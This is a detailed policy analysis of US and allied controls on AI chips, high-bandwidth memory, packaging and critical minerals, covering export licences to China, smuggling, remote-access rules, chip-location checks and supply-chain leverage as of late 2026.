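Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the export control law to publish them. Chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The records list the approved orders as "not shipped". If every approved chip had the H200's TPP score, the total would be about 13.9 billion TPP, equivalent to about 387,000 B200s.

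The Chinese government caused much of the gap between approval and delivery. It wanted buyers to use domestic chips, and they pulled back after it issued guidance. Engadget adds that Chinese officials feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the US terms of sale required the chips to pass through American territory so that the US government could collect its 25 percent.

Some chips did reach China later in the year. Nvidia reported 2.4 billion dollars in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Financial Express reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so 2.4 billion would pay for perhaps 100,000 of them, far fewer than the number reported. Nvidia may have booked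 the rest in other periods or as sales to other places. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments.

Kessler's word "minimal" is therefore poor evidence that American controls were tight in the first half of 2026. The US government had agreed to allow sales, and the Chinese government decided how many chips entered China.

### Smuggling and rented computing

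Chinese companies had other ways to obtain restricted chips. Senator Mike Rounds's office, cited in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, refers to reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions above 100 million dollars. Federal prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An earlier indictment described a route through Thailand and Malaysia. A House committee concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips for its model. Most of this is allegation, and any smuggling that investigators haven't detected would add to the total.

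Renting was probably the larger route, and most companies treated it as legal. The 2023 rule on third countries did not specify whether it covered a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese firm. According to lawyers writing in National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became leading importers of American AI chips while Chinese demand fell.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new limits on this business could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by 44 to 62 billion dollars in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is four to seven times the annual rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its October quarter. The forecast gives only a rough idea of the scale of Chinese use, since the rule also affects other buyers. Nvidia expected no loss of total revenue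 because other customers were waiting for the same chips. The shortage makes the American threat more believable, because a seller loses very little by refusing one buyer when another is ready to pay.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) new limits took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This threshold equals the processing performance of 758 Nvidia H200 chips, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. Earlier in the year, BIS had approved the outright sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba, about a hundred times the threshold.

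If a data centre declines to show who its customers are, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot get around it just by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Data centres used only for product or content recommendations are exempt, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

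The first effects came within days. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers, because the rule also covers Chinese-designed chips made in foreign factories. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the rule could also immediately disrupt advanced chip designers in countries such as Israel unless BIS has already approved them.

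Two weaknesses could reduce the rule's force. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country, so a Chinese company could in principle rent them. BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that export law did not cover the sale of computing power as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to such services, which Congress did not pass. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. A company facing a penalty for past rentals would have good reason to challenge that claim in court.

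### Why the lag of Chinese models settles little

Chinese models trail the best American ones, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Both sides of the debate over export controls cite the length of these gaps, usually in months, treating a short gap as evidence that the controls failed and a long one as evidence that they worked.

A simple calculation shows the trouble with this. Suppose an American developer has N times the computing power of a Chinese one. For both, computing power doubles every D months, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given capability every H months. Effective computing power then goes through 1/D + 1/H doublings a month, and the Chinese developer needs log₂N doublings to reach the American's present level. Its lag in months is

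L = log₂N / (1/D + 1/H).

With an eightfold shortage, a doubling every six months (the estimate that Akimitsu cites) and an assumed H of 12, the lag is 3 / (1/6 + 1/12) = 12 months. If the Chinese developer also learns from the outputs of American models (distillation) and so needs only a quarter of the computing power, the remaining disadvantage is twofold and the lag falls to four months, although the chip shortage is unchanged. A developer with no chip shortage but less efficient algorithms could also be 12 months behind.

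The lag also reflects old and illicit purchases. Chips remain useful for years, so the developer of a model released in 2026 may have relied heavily on hardware it bought before a rule blocked such purchases. If DeepSeek did train on restricted chips, its success is little evidence of what a Chinese developer could do without them. The open-weight lag is an even weaker test of export controls, since a company may keep its best model closed for commercial reasons.

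The controls' effect on the lag can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe what the lag would have been without them. The US government also changed the rules too often for a clean before-and-after comparison.

### Loosened too soon, or self-defeating

Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese companies' behaviour as evidence that China lacks adequate chips of its own. These companies smuggle foreign chips or rent them through third countries, and sellers sought permission for 3.4 million chips in six months, presumably because they expected buyers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argues that Chinese AI still relies heavily on American technology and illicit procurement. On this view, leaks in the controls explain much of China's progress, and the remedy is to close them. A chip shortage should also hurt China more each year as training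 runs grow. The Commerce Department gave up part of that growing advantage when it approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that it carried out a serious security review first. The case for controls is strongest for lithography, because China cannot quickly replace ASML just by spending more money.

Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. As that business disappeared, Chinese companies had to try domestic accelerators they would otherwise have ignored, which gave the makers income and practice. Tom's Hardware describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as behind Nvidia but increasingly serviceable. Beijing then left hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests it thinks China can do without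 them.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency add to the critics' case. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take 12,500 in three years, a number smugglers could supply. At that rate, no control on chips can keep a given capability out of reach for long. Ansari counts this among the main threats to governing AI through compute.

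But the American developer can use the same algorithms on its larger stock of chips. Efficiency gains therefore weaken an attempt to deny China a particular capability much more than an attempt to stay ahead. The waiting H200s are also ambiguous evidence. Chinese companies wanted them, but the Chinese government held them back, apparently accepting slower progress now to gain independence later. Clayton and colleagues predict this response to coercion. Because the government held the chips back, Washington's attempt to slow substitution by selling older chips was never properly tested.

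The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, while giving China a lasting reason to replace American chips. They seem better suited to delaying China by a few years than to holding it back permanently, and their value depends on how the United States uses that time.

### Bills before Congress

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include three chip bills in the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The table gives each bill's content and status as Eastland reported them on 4 December, with related measures below.

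| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits remote access | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Tightens limits on chipmaking machines and presses allies to do the same | Approved for the defence bill, not yet law |
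| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines | Passed the Senate in May 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act | Would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |
| BIS rule on remote access | Requires licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

The AI Overwatch Act would take some discretion away from the president. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January by 42 votes to 2. Under that version, exporters would need a licence to sell chips above a set performance level and could not sell chips above a second, higher level at all. Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

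The MATCH Act deals with the gap in export controls on older lithography machines. As introduced in April, it covered DUV systems and advanced etching tools and gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that the United States would then apply the foreign direct product rule. Negotiators later replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement for American permission.

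### Checking where a chip is

BIS has no dependable way to learn where a chip goes after its sale. The Chip Security Act would allow several remedies, including inspections, statements by the company and signals from the chip itself. In a signal-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than

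300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. A slow reply proves nothing, since a congested network can also cause delay, and the check works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key and answer from another machine.

The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia staff had told him they could do it, though he had nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds (specialist firms that rent out AI chips) to install software that can track its processors for government audits. This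 makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least when customers cooperate.

The Chip Security Act may still produce weak checks. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is computing.

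### Terms for American developers

Nearly all of these instruments apply only once a chip leaves the United States. Nvidia's sale of an accelerator to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so the buyer needs no licence and BIS has no opportunity to set terms. The government's potential control share over American developers is at least as large as over Chinese ones, but the government lacks the legal authority to use it.

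The closest domestic equivalent was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, and it required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 50,000 H200s at their 8-bit peak. The government did not threaten to withhold chips from those who failed to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively feasible, but nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete.

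American companies that build abroad are more exposed to these controls. The November rule on rented computing does not exempt data centres they operate, so they must identify their customers. BIS reviews these licences case by case and could, in theory, add terms about safety testing or reporting. A developer that disliked the terms could build at home instead, or might argue in court that export law does not authorise such terms.

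To set terms at home, Congress would probably have to regulate the sale or use of the chips directly, for example by allowing large deliveries only to registered data centres that report their biggest training runs. A law that applied only to Nvidia's sales would not cover Google's and Amazon's own accelerators, so the duty would have to fall on whoever operates the chips. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use tracking software, which suggests that a seller can include such terms in an ordinary contract. None of the bills in the defence package would extend such terms to American data centres.

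## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

An accelerator combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the two usually come from factories in different countries. American companies design most of the processors, but two South Korean companies make most of the memory. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since the end of 2024, so it is trying to use as leverage a product made mostly by an ally's companies.

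### Why a fast processor needs fast memory

A processor can store tens of megabytes on its own silicon, but the parameters of a large model (the numbers set during training) can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The parameters therefore stay in separate memory chips and must be moved to the processor before it can use them in a calculation.

Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM that deliver 4.8 trillion bytes a second, figures that the House Select Committee on China (2026) cites in a letter on memory supplies. Its processor can do 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit parameter is one byte, so the processor stays fully busy only if it uses each parameter it receives about

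989.5 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 206 times.

Training reuses parameters this often because it handles many pieces of text at once. A model that answers a single user may need each parameter only once per word, which leaves the processor idle more than 99 percent of the time. With memory a tenth as fast, the processor would have to use each parameter about 2,060 times to stay busy. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary by Grunewald and Akula.

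Every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, uses HBM, and a chip with an older generation of it is inferior however fast its processor is. Accelerators can work without HBM. Some use the slower memory of graphics cards, and the American company Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer so that more of the data fits on them.

### Stacks, packages and plants

HBM consists of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of laptops and phones. Manufacturers stack several thin DRAM dies, or pieces of silicon circuitry, on a base die that connects them to the processor, and link the layers with vertical wires called through-silicon vias. Placing the stack right beside the processor allows many more parallel connections than a circuit board would and reduces the power needed to move data.

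One bad layer can ruin a memory stack. If each of 12 layers bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, the share of good stacks is 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89, so about one in nine fails. Advanced packaging can also fail. TSMC's process, CoWoS, mounts the processor and its memory stacks on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. A mistake at this stage can waste the processor and all of its stacks.

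Grunewald and Akula put HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip, a far larger share than gallium's. However, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that higher prices are not a binding constraint for Nvidia and the big cloud companies. Smaller companies and universities lose access to computing power instead.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97 percent of HBM wafers. SK Hynix began high-volume production in 2015 at Icheon, near Seoul, and Samsung also makes its HBM in South Korea. Micron is American, but CSIS estimates that it makes less than 2 percent of its memory in the United States, and its HBM dies come mainly from Japan and Taiwan. Counting production by company headquarters therefore attributes to the United States HBM that is physically made under other governments' jurisdiction. TSMC does most of its packaging in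 Taiwan.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Demand from AI companies led the memory makers to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and both became scarce. DRAM costs rose by an estimated 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025 alone. CSIS cites estimates that data centres would take between 50 and 70 percent of all memory chips in 2026. Dell expected to raise its computer prices by 15 to 20 percent.

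The table compares what the two Korean makers reported in October 2026. The SK Hynix figures come from *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) and a technology blog post, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). The Samsung figures come from a Russian report, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (CNews, 2026), and a Romanian one, *Cursa pentru inteligență artificială golește fabricile de cipuri*.

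| | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Expected duration of the shortage | Through 2030 | Into 2028 |
| Output already sold | All DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation | All of its HBM4, the newest generation, for 2027 |
| Customers with long-term agreements | 14 | 10 |
| Capacity under those agreements | More than half for 2027 and 2028 | 60 to 70 percent |
| Investment in 2026 | At least 40 trillion won (30 billion dollars) | 76.8 trillion won in chip production |

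The Samsung contract figure is uncertain, because CNews gives it as the present level and the Romanian report as a target for 2030.

SK Hynix has requests for more than twice the HBM it can ship. Its third-quarter operating profit was about 80 percent of revenue, an unusually high margin for a manufacturer. Supply will grow slowly because each new generation of HBM needs larger dies, so each wafer yields fewer. New plants also take years to build, and Micron does not expect to open its two in Idaho before 2027. Buyers can adapt somewhat. Nvidia reportedly lowered the memory speed of its upcoming Vera Rubin accelerators by 13 percent so that more of the available HBM would qualify.

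These forecasts come from companies that profit when people believe memory will stay scarce. Investors are less certain. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak amid worries that spending on AI would slow.

For now the memory makers decide who gets HBM, and their contracts settle much of the allocation years ahead. A government could attach terms to the supply most easily before the companies sign, because later it would have to override existing contracts. One clear advantage of HBM as a lever is that few products other than accelerators and supercomputers need it. If a government restricted it, the makers could return some production to ordinary DRAM, which might even benefit phone and car manufacturers.

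### The December 2024 controls

The United States began to restrict HBM sales to China because Chinese accelerators relied on imported memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covers memory with a bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or package) above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of 100 square millimetres is covered if it delivers more than 200 gigabytes a second. Each of the H200's six stacks delivers about 800.

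All HBM in production at the time exceeded the bandwidth density threshold, while ordinary DRAM did not. BIS chose bandwidth density over bandwidth alone so that chip designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to HBM made in Korea. By default, BIS refuses licences for companies headquartered in China and grants them for other companies' operations there.

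HBM stacks can be counted more exactly than most other AI inputs, and one exception relies on this to check compliance. A company from the United States or an allied country may send less advanced HBM to an outside packaging plant in China if the plant returns the finished chips and they are below the performance limits for controlled accelerators. The supplier must compare the number of stacks it sent with the number that came back. If they differ by more than 1 percent, it must resolve the discrepancy before it ships more, and report it to BIS within 60 days if it cannot. On 100,000 stacks the tolerance is 1,000, only enough for 125 accelerators with eight stacks each.

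The larger leak came before the rule applied. American officials had signalled for nine months that controls were coming, and BIS then announced the rule on 2 December but did not require compliance until 31 December. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during the nine months, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month. At eight stacks each, 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators if none fail in packaging, or about 1.1 million at the 70 percent success rate that they assume elsewhere.

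Their commentary also identifies gaps in the rule itself. HBM inside a finished chip falls under the controls on that chip, not those on memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Because the companies' revenues returned to normal, the research firm SemiAnalysis judges that this trade has stopped.

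The controls on equipment for making HBM are incomplete too. BIS restricted the etching machines that cut the deep, narrow holes for through-silicon vias, but it did not restrict equipment for hybrid bonding, which makes stacks thinner and will probably be essential for later generations. Exemptions let Japanese and Dutch companies keep selling older lithography machines under informal agreements with Washington. After Japanese lobbying, BIS also left the Chinese memory maker CXMT off its Entity List. A listing would have required special licences for American sales to the company. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines, was earning 45 percent of its revenue in China.

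Grunewald and Akula want the US government to close these gaps and give less notice next time, even if that means less agreement with allies. The stockpiles support their case for shorter notice. The trade-off is harder for equipment, because the United States relies on Japan and the Netherlands to enforce much of the policy, and pressure that reduces their companies' sales could make them less willing to help.

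### Chinese memory makers

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker but a latecomer to HBM. By February 2026 it was producing second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016. It was reportedly skipping an intermediate version to develop the third generation, which would put it three to four years behind the leaders. Huawei had announced its own HBM in September 2025 but was still mainly using stockpiled Samsung stacks.

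Grunewald and Akula estimate that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million units of HBM in 2026. They call them dies, but their arithmetic works only if they mean stacks:

7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 accelerators.

They compare these accelerators to Nvidia's 2022 H100 and stress that the estimate is highly uncertain. CXMT probably has enough imported equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. After that, it would struggle to expand or to move to newer generations.

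In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) credits the controls with preventing CXMT and the chip manufacturer SMIC from making key components at scale. The committee campaigns for tighter controls, so it is not neutral, but the production estimate is consistent with its claim. A gap of three to four years is long enough to matter in AI, though it may have narrowed by the time the stockpiles run out.

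American policy on finished chips works against the memory controls. If all the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 had been H200s, they would have brought about 5.3 million stacks of advanced HBM into the country. That is three-quarters of what Chinese makers might produce in the whole year, and the imported stacks would have been of a newer generation. Huawei could not easily have used them in its own accelerators, but its customers would have had less need for those accelerators.

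The shortage has also led Apple to argue for limited purchases of Chinese memory for consumer electronics. These purchases would give Chinese makers income and experience in ordinary DRAM. In a July 2026 letter, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, two members of the House Select Committee on China urged the commerce secretary not to allow them.

### American buyers first

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China, makes those sales conditional on US supply. The exporter must certify that they will not cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" for its advanced chips from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times, and will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.

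Neither condition mentions memory. Representative John Moolenaar raised the omission in a letter to the commerce secretary on 14 January. The H200 uses the same type of HBM as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. On those figures, Nvidia would have to build at least 1.3 million more, using 7.8 million stacks of scarce memory. Moolenaar argued that such orders appeared to take memory away from actual or potential American orders.

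He warned in the letter that the shortage "may prevent the requirement from being satisfied". Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) put this more strongly, reporting that tight supplies "will constrain" the number of licences. Nvidia replied that it could fill all approved H200 orders without reducing supply to other customers.

Moolenaar's reading of the rule seems sound. The condition on foundry capacity concerns making processors, but the condition on delays applies whatever the cause, so delays from a memory shortage could breach it. The rule's weak point is that it allows for normal lead times without defining them. When suppliers have sold their output years ahead, an exporter could call almost any wait normal.

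Chinese restrictions held back deliveries, so the supply condition was never really tested. If the other customers waiting for Nvidia's chips in November included American companies that had already placed orders, the certification would have been hard to defend.

The rule also treats memory as a measure of a chip's power. A chip can get case-by-case review only if its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights, the parameters of a trained model, to users it has not disclosed.

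### Whether South Korea could act alone

On paper, South Korea has more leverage over HBM than any other country, since its two HBM makers hold about 79 percent of the market. Its government already licenses exports of strategic goods, which gives it a legal starting point for restricting HBM exports.

The foreign direct product rule brings Korean HBM within the reach of American law. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the result as de facto compliance by other nations. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory plants in China, at Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, and need American permission to supply them with American tools. Washington granted open-ended permission in 2023, announced in 2025 that it would withdraw that permission, and then approved supplies for 2026 only. Annual renewal gives Washington regular opportunities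 to set terms.

The South Korean government has mostly avoided taking a side when pressed. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, and American officials wanted the Korean companies not to replace the lost sales. The government publicly left the decision to the companies. When the United States imposed the HBM controls in December 2024, South Korea's trade ministry predicted a limited effect on Korean business and did not contest the controls. Samsung's large sales to China in the preceding months suggest that neither the company nor the government was in a hurry to limit them before American law required it.

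Using HBM against American developers would be much more costly for South Korea. The country's exports passed 800 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, largely because of the AI boom. The Bank of Korea estimates that exports could be as much as 100 billion dollars below earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut infrastructure spending, according to Ganglani. With an embargo, South Korea would inflict a similar loss on itself, and Washington could respond by withholding machines or spare parts.

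The United States, in turn, depends on South Korea for HBM. It can use export law to stop Korean companies from selling HBM to China, but not to make them sell to Nvidia. If South Korea cut off supply, the United States would have no quick replacement, because Micron has about a fifth of the market and is also struggling to meet demand. This gives South Korea some bargaining power over tariffs or the treatment of Korean companies' plants in China, even if it would never impose a full embargo.

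South Korea would find it hard to impose conditions on AI development by itself. Its companies sell most of their HBM to chip designers such as Nvidia, which then sell accelerators to many developers. A Korean licence would have to require the designer to pass the terms on to its customers and report where each accelerator went. Nvidia has shown that a seller can put tracking requirements in its contracts, but it would be unlikely to enforce Korean terms against American customers without the US government's support. If the two governments agreed on the terms, together they would control almost all of the supply.

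### Taiwan and packaging

Taiwan is in a similar position with packaging, where TSMC has about 90 percent of the market. Taiwan's government can also license exports, and in 2025 it placed Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted customers. That September it announced restrictions on chip sales to South Africa because Pretoria had pressed it to move its representative office out of the city, but it suspended them within days.

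South Africa is a small customer, so the episode is weak evidence of whether Taiwan would defy the United States. Taiwan would face obstacles at least as large as Seoul's. TSMC uses American tools and sells mainly to American companies, and Taiwan depends on American military support. BIS also counts packaging as part of a chip's production when it applies the foreign direct product rule, so American tools on a packaging line can bring the finished chip under American law.

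Packaging may also be easier to replace than HBM. Intel and the specialist packaging companies Amkor and ASE already have related processes, and in 2025 TSMC announced plans for two advanced packaging plants in Arizona. The Arizona plants would reduce American dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC, and they would still need Korean memory.

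## Gallium, rare earths and chipmaking chemicals

Chip factories also depend on metals, gases and chemicals that cost very little compared with the chips. A government that dominates the supply of one of them would give up very little trade by withholding it, but three interruptions since 2019 suggest that this may not stop chip production abroad. China restricted several metals, Japan restricted three chemicals, and a war cut off much of the world's helium. None of these visibly reduced the output of AI chips, although China's controls probably helped it win trade concessions.

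### Where the metals enter AI hardware

An accelerator's transistors are mainly silicon, and gallium matters mostly in the components around the processor. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) names gallium nitride and gallium arsenide, which go into power electronics and radio chips. In a data centre, gallium nitride switches can reduce the electricity lost in a server's power supply, and gallium arsenide lasers can carry data between machines. Germanium goes into optical fibre and some silicon-based chips.

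Gallium has substitutes in some of these uses. A power supply can use silicon switches and waste a little more electricity, and copper cables can replace optical ones over a few metres. Longer optical links would be much harder to build without gallium. China controls almost all of the metal, but AI hardware needs it only in certain parts, so gallium's near-maximum concentration score overstates its importance to AI.

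The rare earths are 17 metals best known for their use in strong magnets. These magnets are used in the motors that position wafers in lithography machines, and in hard drives and cooling fans. Cerium compounds polish wafers, and yttrium oxide protects the inside of etching chambers. Apart from the polishing compounds, most of this material goes into equipment that lasts for years, so a cutoff would delay new chip factories and data centres sooner than it would stop existing ones.

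### China's licences and the ban on American buyers

In August 2023, during its dispute with Western governments over chip technology, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any country. Prices outside China rose sharply, and by early 2025 European prices for both metals had at least roughly doubled.

In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its memory controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States. The ban changed less than it seemed to, because Chinese customs had recorded no direct shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of that year. American companies turned to suppliers in Europe and Southeast Asia, according to *China lifts gallium, germanium export curbs to US amid trade thaw* (Sharma, 2025).

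Some of what American buyers imported from other countries had probably come from China. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in nearly the whole of the previous three years. Neither country is a large producer. Gallium should be even easier to reroute, because American industry uses only about 20 tonnes a year, roughly one lorry load. A ban on exports to a single country works only if the supplier can also control what buyers in other countries resell.

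The table shows the position in early December 2026. It draws on VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
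| Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | April 2025 | In force |
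| Wider rare-earth rules, including foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### The October 2025 rules and advanced chips

With its rules of 9 October 2025, China tried to control its materials after they had left the country. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export a product if more than 0.1 percent of it was Chinese rare-earth material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). It would also have needed permission if it used Chinese technology for extracting or processing rare earths. The approach resembles the American foreign direct product rule.

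The threshold was a share of the product's value, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) explains. A 30,000-dollar accelerator would have reached it with 30 dollars' worth of the listed materials, probably more than such a chip contains. A 200-million-dollar lithography machine would have reached it with 200,000 dollars' worth, which is more plausible given its motors and magnets. Based on content alone, the rule would have covered chipmaking machines more easily than chips.

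China's commerce ministry also planned to decide case by case on rare earths for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials for producing either. The same review would have applied to rare earths for research on AI with potential military uses. The logic chip category includes all current frontier accelerators. The memory threshold fits flash storage rather than HBM, whose stacks have far fewer layers.

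Of the mineral controls, this one came closest to targeting AI. To enforce it, the ministry would have had to trace tiny quantities of material through several manufacturers in different countries. China suspended the rules on 7 November, before the provisions on foreign-made goods took effect, so the ministry's ability to do this was never tested.

### What China gained

President Trump first responded to the October rules by threatening a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a complete ban on critical software. Three weeks after the rules were announced, he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States reduced its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent. In return, China was to keep rare earths flowing, resume buying American soybeans and act against the illegal fentanyl trade, according to oPeniazoch.sk's *Čína na rok ruší časť obmedzení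 vývozu vzácnych zemín*.

In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to the firms they majority-own, which would have closed an easy way around export controls. In another concession, it agreed to postpone this rule for a year while China postponed its own, as Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) reports. The exchange is fairly good evidence that mineral controls can win relief from a technology control.

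It is harder to say how much China's mineral controls contributed to the tariff cut, because China also offered other things and both governments wanted to end an expensive trade war. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), credits the controls with helping to make Washington back down.

China did not obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Five weeks after the truce, it gained permission to buy H200s, but no public evidence links that permission to minerals.

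The suspensions came up for renewal in November 2026. That month, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting the renting of AI chips abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. It still extended the suspension of the October rules on 9 November and the suspension of the ban on 24 November, after the summit.

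The threat of renewed mineral controls therefore did not deter a significant new chip control. It may have restrained Washington in other ways, but no one outside the negotiations can tell. The extensions are short, so China can soon use the threat again. The wider tariff truce and the suspension of the October rules both expire on 10 January 2027. The day after China extended the second suspension, the United States announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

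### Yttrium and the licences that remained

China never suspended the export licence requirements it introduced in April 2025, which seem to have restricted supply more than the better-known ban. Their effect is clearest for yttrium, though the figures come from a secondhand summary, UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* (2026). Chinese exports of yttrium oxide had fallen to about two-fifths of their 2023–24 average. Japan received 4,000 kilograms in September 2026, compared with 51,000 a year earlier.

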